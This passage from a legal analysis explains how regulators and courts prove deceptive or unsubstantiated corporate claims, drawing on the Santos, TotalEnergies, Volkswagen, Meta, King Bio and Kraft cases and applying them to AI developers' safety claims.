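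Finally, she looked at Santos's grounds. *Greenwashing under scrutiny* (Schoff, Noble and Barrese, 2026) reports that she analyzed the company's records from the time at length and found that Santos had met its burden of producing evidence. She considered the governance, checking and expert advice that had gone into the targets over several years. She also accepted some fairly thin assumptions, including some based on preliminary research into the size of the hydrogen market. The uncertainty in Santos's figures did not make its grounds unreasonable, because any plan of this length would contain some uncertainty.

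ACCR's other claims failed because the judge held that investors would have understood "clean energy" to mean energy cleaner than fuels such as coal, and "zero emissions" hydrogen to mean hydrogen with no net emissions after capture and offsets. Government and industry publications had used the hydrogen terms in similarly loose ways.

Riona Moodley, a climate litigation researcher at the University of New South Wales, thinks the ruling depended on the evidence Santos could produce, as Darnell (2026) reports in *Santos case ruling is not green light for greenwashing*. A company that announced the same targets without the years of internal work would be in a much weaker position. But the ruling also relied heavily on the judge's view of what investors would expect, which is open to challenge. The panel that reviewed JBS's advertising thought ordinary shoppers would infer a documented and evaluated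 plan. It is a little strange to assume that investors, who have more reason to care about a plan's quality, would expect less analysis behind it. ACCR appealed in March 2026, arguing that the judgment sets a standard well below what investors expect and leaves them to work out the assumptions for themselves.

Australian regulators can rely on the same rule. In June 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Australian Gas Networks over an advertising campaign claiming that the gas it distributed would be renewable within a generation. The commission alleges that the company lacked reasonable grounds for the claim, given the technical and economic barriers. Australian Gas Networks may find it harder to use Santos's defense, because its campaign addressed the general public and, according to the commission, made the claim without qualification.

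### TotalEnergies and the undisclosed scenario

A French court reached a different result on a pledge quite similar to Santos's, also in a suit by private groups. Greenpeace France and two other organizations sued TotalEnergies in 2022 over the publicity around its name change from Total. The oil company had advertised its "ambition" to be carbon neutral by 2050 and a major player in the energy transition. On October 23, 2025, the Paris court held that the company had misled consumers.

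TotalEnergies argued that an ambition is not a promise. According to Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025), the court found instead that the statements conveyed a present and concrete commitment, and that consumers would hardly notice the difference between "ambition" and "commitment". The New York judge had thought that using "ambition" instead might protect JBS. Both were estimating how consumers read a word, and neither seems to have relied on a consumer survey.

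The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris considered what TotalEnergies' language implied about its current conduct, without deciding whether the company could become carbon neutral by 2050. The court explains in its summary, *Jugement Greenpeace, Les amis de la Terre et Notre Affaire à Tous* (2025), that TotalEnergies had used "carbon neutrality" in the sense of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Consumers would therefore assume that the company was following the scientific advice associated with that agreement, to start reducing fossil fuel production immediately. TotalEnergies was instead increasing its oil and gas production under its own scenario, and had not told consumers this.

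This reasoning avoids most of the difficulty with future claims, because a court can check a company's current production and investments. It also made the quality of TotalEnergies' plan largely irrelevant. The company said that independent third parties had validated its path to neutrality, but the court objected that the company had not told consumers the path departed from the scientific recommendations.

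The judgment is probably weakest on materiality. TotalEnergies produced survey results showing that French consumers choose an energy supplier mainly on price. The court replied that the claims had "clearly" altered consumers' behavior, without explaining how it knew. Hogan Lovells' *The concept of greenwashing in light of the Paris Judicial Court's judgment* reasonably finds this unconvincing.

The victory was also narrow. The court found only three of the 44 challenged communications misleading, according to Jones Day's *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (2025). It set aside most of the others, including the company's climate reports, because they gave information about the group without promoting a product. The three misleading communications appeared on the companies' websites, some of them on pages with titles such as "Five good reasons to choose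 us".

The court ordered the companies to stop the misleading claims, publish the judgment on their website for 180 days, and pay each group €8,000 in damages, along with €15,000 in legal costs. These sums are trivial for an oil company, so the companies probably minded the order to publish more. TotalEnergies said it would not appeal.

### What the European Union requires since September 2026

The Paris court referred to a new European law, Directive 2024/825, but did not rest its decision on it. The directive has applied since September 2026 and amends the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It says what a company must have behind a claim about future environmental performance when it makes the claim to consumers:

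- clear, objective and verifiable commitments that are publicly accessible;
- a detailed and realistic implementation plan, with measurable targets, deadlines and the resources to meet them;
- regular checks of the plan by an independent expert, whose findings consumers can see.

A claim without this support is misleading if it is likely to affect a consumer's decision to buy. The directive does not ban such claims in all circumstances, so a company could still argue, as TotalEnergies did, that its customers care only about price. The new rule covers only environmental performance, so a pledge about safety or security remains subject to the older, more general ban on misleading practices.

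Santos defended its roadmap largely with internal records, which it had to produce only because ACCR sued. A company making a similar environmental claim to European consumers has to publish its commitments and make an independent expert's findings on its plan available, much as a company must already hold evidence for a claim about the present. If the public commitments or the expert are missing, an enforcer can show the defect without a subpoena. JBS, which was still exploring how to reach its target in 2023, would clearly not meet these requirements.

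The harder disputes will be over whether a published plan is "realistic". Justice Markovic faced a similar question, and a court could answer this one as generously as she did. But an enforcer should at least be able to check the company against the plan's deadlines and the expert's regular reports long before 2040.

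## How investigators establish what a company actually did

New York needed a subpoena to learn how little planning JBS had done. Investigators usually start with records that are easy to obtain, and test the product themselves if they can, because they need some reason to suspect a company before they spend months reading its files. Later, they demand internal documents and question the people who wrote them.

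Investigators also have to consider whether a court will admit what they find. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states' rules resemble, require whoever offers an item to authenticate it by giving the jury enough reason to conclude that it is what they claim. This standard is fairly easy to meet. Companies put much more effort into disputing what the evidence means or keeping it from investigators.

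### Public records and complaints

Complaints, police reports and recall notices can show that something went wrong, roughly when, and who was affected. They are poor evidence of how often problems occur, because most people never report a problem and a company with a billion users will get many complaints however careful it is.

In New Mexico's child safety case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, a state investigator testified that his unit received dozens of reports a month about sextortion on Instagram. In sextortion, someone threatens to release a child's nude images, usually to get money. But the unit's commander testified that most of the reports Meta sent were "junk tips", according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The number of reports therefore depends on Meta's reporting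 habits as well as on the amount of abuse.

An agency can authenticate an official record with a certified copy. A complaint is harder to use as proof that its contents are true, because an out-of-court statement offered for that purpose is hearsay. The enforcer normally has to call the person who complained as a witness. But a court may admit the same complaint to show only that the company had been warned.

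### Volkswagen and proof by measurement

Outsiders can sometimes establish what a company did by measuring its product. Diesel cars emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. US regulators certify a model after it passes a laboratory test on rollers, and Volkswagen's diesels had passed. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on ordinary roads. The engineers fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them over five routes in California that included highways, city streets and hills (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014).

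| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit |
| --- | --- |
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit |

The BMW made the Volkswagens' results hard to dismiss, because difficult roads or faulty instruments would presumably have affected it too. Both Volkswagens also met the emissions limit when tested on rollers at the California Air Resources Board, the state's air quality regulator, so they were capable of running cleanly.

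Still, the engineers had tested only two Volkswagens and could not say why they behaved this way. The California board and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent more than a year finding out. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall intended to fix the problem. The board retested the cars, found little improvement, and concluded that none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results. The two agencies then made clear that they would not certify the company's 2016 diesels without a better explanation.

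In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a "defeat device", software that recognized a laboratory test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel and ran the full emissions controls only during the test. The EPA's notice of violation (2015) covered about 482,000 cars in the United States and put their emissions at up to 40 times the limit. The measurements undermined Volkswagen's explanations, but the company probably made the admission because of the threat to next year's sales, a kind of leverage that a consumer protection agency rarely has.

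The FTC sued Volkswagen in March 2016 over its "clean diesel" advertising. It alleged that the company had sold or leased more than 550,000 cars over seven years by claiming, among other things, that they had low emissions and met emissions standards. Volkswagen had already admitted the practice, so the FTC mainly had to show what the advertisements conveyed and that it mattered to buyers. The company settled three months later and agreed to offer owners buybacks and compensation worth up to about $10 billion.

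Engineers authenticate measurements by testifying about their instruments, calibration and raw data. Companies usually challenge the test conditions or the choice of sample. Outsiders can test a released AI model in a similar way, but they can't tell from this whether its developer ran the pre-release tests it promised.

### Undercover testing

Some conduct is visible only to a particular kind of user, so investigators may have to pose as one. The office of New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, set up Facebook and Instagram accounts for fictional children before he sued Meta in December 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* reports that these accounts received sexually explicit material even when the fictional children had shown no interest in it. The state also alleged that Meta failed to disable the account of a fictional mother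 who offered her 13-year-old daughter for trafficking. According to ABC 17 News, three men who allegedly solicited the decoys for sex had been arrested by the end of May 2024.

An investigator can authenticate this evidence by testifying about how they created each account and saved what it received. The test shows how the platform responded to known inputs, but because the investigators chose those inputs, it does not show how often real children have the same experience.

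Meta attacked the investigation in its opening statement at trial. The Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico claims Meta ‘puts profits over safety’ as trial begins* reports that Meta's lawyer, Kevin Huff, accused investigators of using a real woman's photograph, without telling her, to portray a 13-year-old called "Issa Bee". He also said they had evaded Meta's safeguards by listing the girl as an adult.

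The accusation about the photograph concerns the investigators' ethics and has little bearing on what the account received. The accusation about age is more relevant, because Meta's protections for teenagers would not apply to an account it believed belonged to an adult. But Huff also acknowledged that many children under 13 lie about their age to open accounts, so a decoy account with a false age could still be realistic.

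### Investigative demands

Outside tests rarely show what a company knew, so investigators eventually need its records. An investigative demand can compel the company to provide them before anyone files a lawsuit. The FTC's version can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony.

An agency can demand information from a company without first proving a violation. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on suspicion, or "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The demand must still be within the agency's authority, reasonably definite, and limited to relevant information. If a developer has said that it tests every model before release, a well-drafted demand might cover a dated list of releases, the test results for each, and the messages in which staff approved the launch.

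Companies usually raise some combination of three objections:

- **Overbreadth.** A request for "all communications about safety" could cover most of an AI developer's email. The two sides generally negotiate a list of employees, a date range and search terms.
- **Privilege.** A company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Sending a lawyer a copy of a test report does not make the results privileged.
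- **Trade secrets.** These rarely justify withholding a document completely, because an agency or court can limit who sees it. The restrictions may still keep the public from learning what the investigators found.

A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it, which can take months. Once a lawsuit begins, each side can demand evidence from the other, so the enforcer must also disclose evidence from its own investigation.

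### Internal messages and metrics

Companies rarely claim that documents from their own files are fake. Hearsay is also less of an obstacle than it is with complaints, because courts generally admit an employee's statements about their work against the employer if the employee made them while holding the job.

New Mexico's lawyer Donald Migliori organized his opening statement around this kind of evidence. *New Mexico goes to trial to accuse Meta of facilitating child predators* describes how he alternated slides of "what Meta said" and "what Meta knew". Meta had publicly presented the safety of young users as a high priority, but Migliori told the jury that internal messages showed the company put growth and free expression first. According to Newsday, he also said that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg knew, despite his public statements to the contrary, that children under 13 widely used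 the platforms.

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court later cited several internal documents in its findings:

- a report from 2018 that described features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like";
- an assessment from June 2019, which found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers;
- an October 2020 chat in which an employee blamed the "People You May Know" feature for 80% of prohibited connections between adults and minors;
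- a presentation from August 2022, which estimated that 18.3% of Instagram's teenage users showed behaviors associated with problematic use over a week.

These documents are not equally strong evidence. The 2019 and 2022 figures came from research whose methods Meta's lawyers could explain or challenge, while the chat gives one employee's number with no indication of how they arrived at it. A bad result also does not prove that Meta ignored safety, because Meta had to look for the problem to find it.

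Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. Rules of evidence partly address this objection by letting a company introduce the rest of a document when fairness requires it. A broader worry is that companies that study the harm they cause create more evidence against themselves than companies that don't. The fairest way to use internal research is probably to ask what the company told the public after it had the results, and what it did about them.

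Huff's main answer was that Meta openly admits that its systems miss harmful content and that children use its apps. "That's disclosure, not deception," he said. Meta does publish reports estimating how common violations of its rules are, but in the second phase of the case Judge Bryan Biedscheid found them inadequate. An expert testified that the reports measured Meta's ability to detect problems rather than how often problems occurred. Meta's home page had no direct link to the reports, and few of the people who heard the company's reassuring statements would have read them.

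### Testimony, experts and audits

Documents often don't show who acted on them. Sworn testimony can help, and a deposition (recorded questioning before trial) commits a witness to an answer. New Mexico has limited power to make out-of-state witnesses attend a trial, so in its case against Meta the state played recorded depositions of the company's executives. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trial against Meta in New Mexico highlights video depositions by top executives* describes one in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, was asked repeatedly whether Instagram should do everything it can to keep teenagers safe. His answer was reasonable, but it promised less than an advertisement would. "I think we should do what we can," he said, adding that on a platform with over two billion people, some problematic content would get through.

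Either side can also question a representative who speaks for an organization. Meta benefited when New Mexico's representative testified that companies including Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had also contributed to the harm, and that criminals mainly use Snapchat for sextortion.

Former employees can explain internal jargon and say whether a warning reached management. Arturo Bejar, who ran a protection team at Meta until 2015 and advised Instagram from 2019 to 2021, testified that the product was "very good at connecting people with interests", including men with a sexual interest in little girls. Companies tend to reply that a former employee left too long ago, saw only part of the business, or holds a grudge. Some potential witnesses fear retaliation, although SB 53 protects certain AI developers' employees who report serious risks.

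Experts interpret evidence that jurors cannot easily assess. A court first checks their qualifications and methods, and the other side can call its own experts. New Mexico's expert Zachary Ward used Meta's data to estimate that an average of 180,116 people aged 13 to 17 in the state used Instagram each month between 2018 and 2024. He also estimated from a student survey that one in ten of the state's children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media.

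Meta's experts testified that research had not definitively established that social media causes such harm. Judge Biedscheid considered their approach too restrictive and preferred to look at the evidence as a whole. Their scientific point is still serious, because it is difficult to infer causes from a survey even after adjusting for other factors. But the point matters more to a claim that Meta caused an epidemic of depression than to a claim that Meta concealed risks it knew about.

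An audit can show whether a control existed and worked over a period, but only within the scope the auditor examined. PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed Facebook's privacy program for 2015 to 2017 and found its controls effective. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained users' data through an app. An enforcer reading a favorable audit therefore needs to know what the auditor tested and how much the auditor relied on the company's own account.

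### The verdict against Meta

In his closing argument, Huff told the jury that the state had to prove that Meta "intentionally lied about its intentions", and that Meta's work on safety showed it had not. The jury found against Meta on March 24, 2026, after one day of deliberation (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026, *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability*). New Mexico's statute is harder to meet than the FTC's deception test because the state has to show that the company knew its statements were false or misleading. The jury agreed that Meta had made such statements and had engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took advantage of children's inexperience, according to Fortune (2026).

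The jury counted 37,500 violations on each of the two claims and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, a total of $375 million. The state had sought more than $2 billion by counting about 208,700 teenage users on each claim. The judge told jurors to count only the minors who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of the alleged risks, or who would have stayed away if it had.

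Juries do not give reasons, so it is hard to know whether the decoys, the documents or the witnesses mattered most. The Albuquerque Journal reports that one juror, Molly Archuleta, said that two of the 12 had dissented and that 37,500 represented 25% of the state's teenagers. She also believed that Meta had proved it cares about children. Huff's evidence of sincerity seems to have had some effect, but it did not defeat the claims.

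After a second phase without a jury, Judge Biedscheid ruled in August 2026 that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for measures such as mental health treatment, and to make changes including stopping overnight notifications to minors. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026) reports that he did not order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithm, which would probably have conflicted with the First Amendment and with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), he also left strict age verification mandates to the legislature. Meta said it would appeal both the verdict and the nuisance ruling.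 The nuisance ruling concerns harm more than false statements, so it supports future deception cases less than the verdict does.

### A pattern or a lapse

Companies often admit to an incident but call it a lapse. If the company's published statement described only its normal procedure, the enforcer needs evidence of what the company normally did, beyond the single incident.

Investigators can use a random sample to test a company's claim about how often it followed a procedure. Suppose a developer says that its safety board reviews 95% of launches, and investigators pick 20 launches at random from a much longer list. If the claim is true, they should find about one launch that the board missed, and the chance of finding five or more is less than 0.3%. Five misses would be strong evidence against the claim, but only if the sample was random. If investigators found those five by following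 up complaints, there might be no others on the list.

Investigators also need a larger sample when the product varies more. Volkswagen installed its software across whole model lines, so tests of two cars revealed a lot about hundreds of thousands of others. Instagram shows different things to different people, so a few decoy accounts reveal much less about what other users see, and the state's case also needed Meta's own figures.

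Repeated warnings help to show that a company knew about a pattern. Investigators can build a timeline that puts each warning, with its date and recipients, beside the public statements that followed it. The evidence that the chief executive knew is weak if a warning never left a research team, and much stronger if the chief executive received it a month before repeating the claim. A third warning to the chief executive makes it difficult to call the claim a mistake.

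New Mexico used a similar approach in a separate case about Facebook's promises on privacy and harmful content. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Judge Francis Mathew pointed to 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years, and found that Facebook had continued to make promises after employees warned that it could not keep them. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* quotes him describing the falsehoods as "systematically broadcast".

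After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook promised to tell users when apps misused their data. According to the judge's order, it notified users about two apps out of thousands. That looks more like a policy of not notifying users than an oversight, though the comparison would be more informative if we knew how many of those apps had misused data.

After a jury found Meta liable, the judge ordered it in October 2026 to pay New Mexico $25 billion (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). Meta objected that the state had not shown that any New Mexican saw, relied on or was harmed by the statements. New Mexico Attorney General Raúl Torrez said the company had signaled it would appeal.

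The libertarian Cato Institute's *Your Speech Will Pay for New Mexico’s $25 Billion Meta Penalty* argues that the judgment treats unavoidable mistakes as deception. The statements the jury found deceptive include Zuckerberg's claim that Meta takes down harmful misinformation when it sees it, but he had added, "Of course there are mistakes that we make." A platform with billions of posts will make a huge number of errors even if its systems work well.

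This is a strong objection to any case that relies on a collection of bad examples. To overcome it, an enforcer needs an error rate, or proof that the company knew its performance was much worse than it implied. The objection is much weaker against the promise about apps, because Facebook could control whether it sent the notifications.

### Missing and destroyed records

A company generally has to preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if it would normally delete them. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if the company carelessly loses electronic records and cannot replace them, a court can take steps to repair the harm to the other side, such as letting it present evidence about the loss. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the records, the court can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavorable to the company, or enter judgment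 against it.

In Epic Games' antitrust case against Google, the judge found that Google had let employees' chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours when it should have preserved them. In 2023 he told the jury it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for Epic, though it had plenty of other evidence.

Destroying records to obstruct an investigation can also be a crime. In 2017, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, among other charges over its diesel cars. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi had deleted thousands of documents after an in-house lawyer let colleagues know that an order to preserve them was coming.

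Enforcers also have to preserve their own evidence. Meta publicly accused New Mexico of disposing of data from devices that the state's investigators had used. A court that accepted such an accusation could limit what the decoy evidence proved or penalize the state for the loss.

The rules of evidence let a party use the absence of an entry in a regularly kept record to show that an event did not happen. If an AI developer logs every safety test and has no entry for a particular model, a jury could reasonably conclude that nobody tested it. If the developer keeps no logs, the absence of an entry proves much less, and the enforcer will have to rely on testimony from the people who were supposed to run the tests.

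## What must be proved, by whom and to what standard

If an AI developer has no record of a safety test, the consequences in court depend on who has to prove what. An enforcer needs much less evidence to prove that the developer lacked support for a claim than to prove that the test never happened.

### False claims and unsubstantiated claims

Suppose a developer advertises that its safeguards block 99% of attempts to get help with making a biological weapon. To prove the claim false, an enforcer must show that the true rate is lower, probably by running a large set of attempts and then defending the choice of attempts in court. The enforcer could instead prove the claim unsubstantiated by showing that the developer lacked adequate evidence for the figure when it published it. If nobody at the company had measured the rate, the claim is unsubstantiated even if the true rate turns out to be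 99.5%.

The FTC announced this second theory in 1972, in a case about Un-Burn, a Pfizer product advertised as eliminating the pain of sunburned skin. According to Quimbee's *In re Pfizer, Inc*, the FTC's complaint alleged that Pfizer had no scientific basis for this claim and that its advertisements misleadingly implied that it did. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, explains that the advertisements were closer to entertainment and did not deceive anyone about scientific testing. The FTC still said that making a product claim without a reasonable basis was unfair, whether or not the claim was true.

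*Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (BBB National Programs, 2021) recounts that the FTC's reasoning was partly about fairness, because it thought buyers should not have to enter into "an economic gamble" to find out whether a product works. The reasoning was also about cost, since a manufacturer can usually test a product once for much less than its customers would lose by each trying it. Hobbs, an adviser to the FTC's chairman who helped draft the opinion, recalls that it used a cost-benefit analysis, with a sliding scale for how much evidence a claim needs.

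In its 1984 policy statement on substantiation, the FTC added an argument from deception. A seller who makes an objective claim implies that there is a reasonable basis for it, and buyers would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew the seller had none. On this view, an unsubstantiated claim does contain a false statement, but about the seller's evidence rather than the product.

If an advertisement says "tests prove", the seller must have the tests. Otherwise, the FTC decides how much evidence is enough by considering the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of developing the evidence, and the amount that experts in the field think reasonable. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), a law firm handbook, still gives the last factor as the general guideline. The consequences of error are a good reason to demand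 strong evidence for the claim about biological weapons. Expert opinion may be less helpful, because experts do not yet agree on how to measure a safeguard's success. But the developer chose to publish a precise number, so it has little ground to object if the FTC asks how it got that number.

The timing of the evidence also matters. A developer that first measures its safeguards after receiving an FTC letter has already violated Section 5, even if the results are excellent. The FTC may still consider those results when deciding whether to sue, whether the earlier evidence was inadequate, and how broad an order it needs. It acknowledges that it is often inappropriate to sue over a claim that later evidence has proved true. A company charged with making a false claim can use evidence from any date.

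Substantiation is most useful against claims about performance, which may be hard to prove true or false. It adds less when a developer says that its safety board reviews every launch, because the developer decides whether those reviews happen, and the minutes that would substantiate the statement would also show whether it was true. A developer could also argue that the FTC's policy doesn't apply to statements about its internal procedures, since the policy covers objective claims about "the item or service advertised".

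### King Bio and the burden in California

California separates the power to demand evidence from the burden of proving a violation. In *National Council Against Health Fraud, Inc. v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2003), a California Court of Appeal case, a private group sued over the advertising for 50 homeopathic remedies, which contain extremely small quantities of their ingredients. King Bio said that its products relieved various problems, including colds, stress, snoring and tobacco cravings. The group tested none of the products. Its expert testified that homeopathic remedies in general do not work, and the group argued that King Bio should have to prove that its own did. The trial court ruled for King Bio as soon as the group finished presenting its case.

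The appeals court agreed. Under section 17508 of California's Business and Professions Code, the attorney general and certain other officials can demand in writing that an advertiser provide evidence of the facts behind a claim. If the reply is inadequate, they can ask a court to stop or change the claim, or they can warn the public while protecting trade secrets. The legislature did not give private plaintiffs this power, and the court refused to let them get the same result by suing. It thought the distinction was rational because only a few officials can make these demands, whereas an unlimited number of private plaintiffs could use them to harass advertisers.

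Even the attorney general keeps the burden of proof after filing a lawsuit. If she asks a developer to support its 99% figure and gets no answer, she has a good reason to sue and useful evidence, but she still has to prove that the claim is false or misleading. The FTC, by contrast, treats a lack of evidence for a claim as a violation in itself. The California court described the two systems as very similar, reasoning that the FTC also has to prove a claim false or misleading. That description is hard to reconcile with the FTC's substantiation policy unless "misleading" includes the implied claim that the seller has evidence.

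The court accepted that judges shift the burden of proof to a defendant in rare cases, when the defendant has probably done something wrong and the wrongdoing has made it practically impossible for the plaintiff to prove the case. It saw no such difficulty here, since anyone could buy the remedies and test them.

This reasoning does not apply well to a developer's internal safety tests, which no customer can buy. But keeping test results confidential is not necessarily wrongdoing, so a private plaintiff would probably still bear the burden of proof and have to demand the records during the lawsuit. Courts can limit such demands. The group suing King Bio had sent it 1,053 written questions and requests, and the court upheld an order protecting the company from them.

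Other courts have followed the decision. In *Kwan v. Sanmedica* (Erickson, 2017), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a private suit over a product called SeroVital because the plaintiff alleged only that the seller's claims were unsubstantiated. LexBlog's *Long Live the King Bio* (2017) reports that most of the states it discusses, like California, let only government officials demand substantiation.

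False claims and unsupported ones are harder to separate in practice. Tushnet's *Rosendez v. Green Pharmaceuticals* (2017) describes a private suit over SnoreStop, a homeopathic snoring remedy. The trial court gave no weight to the seller's expert but still ruled against the plaintiffs because they had not tested the product. An appeals court reversed in an unpublished opinion. The reversal seems sensible, because an expert who explains why a product has no scientific basis may also give good reason to think it doesn't work. In a 2023 case over "cruelty-free" labels, listed in Syfert's *National Council Against Health Fraud Inc v King Bio Pharmaceuticals Inc*, a federal court noted that the consumers had done more than call the labels false and wait for the company to prove otherwise.

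### Materiality and Kraft's cheese

An enforcer who has proved that a claim was false or unsubstantiated must also show that it mattered to buyers. With a presumption of materiality, the enforcer does not have to start with a survey or a witness, but the company can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that buyers did not care. In *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), the FTC relied on a presumption for one claim and on evidence for another.

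In the early 1980s, Kraft was losing sales of its Singles cheese slices to cheaper imitation slices. It responded by advertising that five ounces of milk went into each slice, and it linked the milk to the calcium that children need. The statement about milk was literally true, but processing removes about 30% of the calcium, and most imitation slices contained about as much calcium as Kraft's. The FTC found that the campaign falsely implied both that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and that it had more than most imitation slices.

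In *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Flaum, 1992), a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's order. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express, concerns health or safety, or is implied and the seller intended to make it. It applied the presumption about intended claims to the comparison between Kraft Singles and imitation slices because Kraft's internal documents showed that it had designed the advertisements to convey that comparison. The FTC also noted that sales had risen although Singles cost about 40% more than imitation slices.

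For the comparison with milk, the FTC relied on evidence from Kraft's own files. In Kraft's surveys, 71% of respondents said calcium was extremely or very important in their decision to buy Singles. Kraft had also continued the campaign after warnings from its own advertising agency, the television network ABC and a consumer group, and after the FTC and California's attorney general had told it they were investigating. A senior executive recommended leaving the text unchanged because sales were growing for the first time in four years, largely thanks to the advertisements. Flaum thought it reasonable to infer that Kraft believed the claim helped sales.

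Kraft replied that its surveys showed only that buyers cared about calcium. The false part of the claim was the difference between 70% and 100% of the calcium in five ounces of milk. Kraft also had a survey on that difference, in which only 1.7% of respondents said they would stop buying Singles if they learned how much calcium processing removed. The court was not persuaded, partly because expert witnesses had agreed that consumers would prefer a slice with all of the calcium.

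Kraft was right that materiality depends on the false part of a claim, not on its general subject. But its survey counted only people who would stop buying the product, and missed those who would buy less of it or refuse to pay 40% more. A better survey would have shown an accurate advertisement to one group and a misleading one to a comparable group, then compared what they chose to buy.

The court also asked only whether substantial evidence supported the FTC's findings, rather than deciding the issue afresh. It showed the FTC the same deference on what the advertisements meant. Kraft had argued that the FTC should have to survey consumers before finding an implied claim, because five commissioners might see messages that ordinary viewers would not. Flaum held that the FTC may rely on its own reading if the implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement, although he found Kraft's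 argument compelling as policy. A state attorney general who sues in an ordinary court cannot count on this deference, so she has more reason to commission a survey.

The presumptions remain part of the law. A later federal appeals decision on FindLaw applies them to claims about a product's purpose, safety, efficacy, cost and performance, among other things, and an outline of advertising law from ANA (2025), an advertisers' association, still cites *Kraft*. But the economists Higgins and McChesney, in *Why wonder bread lost no dough*, suggest that many of the claims the FTC challenges are not material to consumers. They examine a case in which a company settled with the FTC and its share price did not fall. A steady share price is fairly weak evidence of this, however, because investors may expect a settlement to be cheap.

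An enforcer could presume that "We test every model before release" is material, both because it is an express claim and because it concerns safety. The developer would probably reply that its customers choose models for their abilities and price. The enforcer could answer with questionnaires in which corporate customers asked about safety tests, or sales presentations that used the tests to win them over.

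### When knowledge matters

Regulators usually don't have to prove intent to establish deception, mainly because a buyer who relies on a false claim is no better off if the seller sincerely believed it. Another reason is that it is reasonable to make a company correct an honest mistake, and *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* describes an order to stop the practice as the FTC's main enforcement tool. Punishing a company for an honest mistake is harder to justify, so regulators tend to need proof of knowledge as the consequences get more severe.

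California's false advertising statute, which the UCL incorporates, takes a middle position. According to the California Court of Appeal, it covers statements that the speaker knew, or with reasonable care should have known, were untrue or misleading. A developer's press office could violate the statute by falsely announcing that every model had passed its safety tests, without first asking the people who ran them.

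To obtain civil penalties for a violation of one of its consumer protection rules, the FTC must show that the company knew its conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances fairly imply it knew. Many state statutes also reserve some penalties for willful violations. New Mexico had to prove knowledge even to establish that Meta was liable.

Federal securities fraud requires more than carelessness. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission must prove an intent to deceive when it sues under Section 10(b). Most federal courts also accept recklessness, meaning that the speaker ignored an obvious danger of misleading investors. Either can be hard to prove against a large company if a warning never reached the executive who spoke to investors, because courts disagree about when they can combine what different employees knew.

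Executives can also be personally liable for deception. The FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* warns that anyone who participates in deceptive marketing may be liable, and that people with authority over the marketing must check that its claims have adequate support. Courts have generally issued orders against executives who took part in the deception or had authority to control it. Before making an executive repay consumers, they have also required some form of knowledge, which can include reckless indifference to the truth or deliberately avoiding it. A chief executive who approves a safety claim without reading the test results therefore risks an order, and is more likely to have to repay consumers if someone had warned her about the results.

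Honest belief may protect AI developers more under SB 53, which exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

### Reliance and loss

The purpose of a private lawsuit is usually to compensate the person who brings it, so that person has to connect the false statement to their own loss. A public enforcer is trying to protect the public by stopping the statement, preferably before many people act on it. If the enforcer had to prove reliance, it would need to find customers who remembered reading the statement, and it couldn't act until the statement had misled them. Proof of materiality partly replaces this evidence, because a statement likely to affect people's decisions will probably affect some of them.

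The FTC once had to show that a seller had injured its competitors. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* describes a 1931 case about an "anti-fat remedy" that people could not safely take without medical supervision. The US Supreme Court ruled against the FTC because the agency had not shown that the seller harmed a competitor. Congress responded in 1938 by prohibiting unfair and deceptive practices directly, so that consumers would get the same protection as businesses.

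Individual consumers can matter again when an enforcer asks for money. A court that orders refunds has to estimate how much people paid because of the deception, and a court that imposes per-violation penalties has to decide what counts as a violation, as the New Mexico court did in the case against Meta.

### Standards of proof

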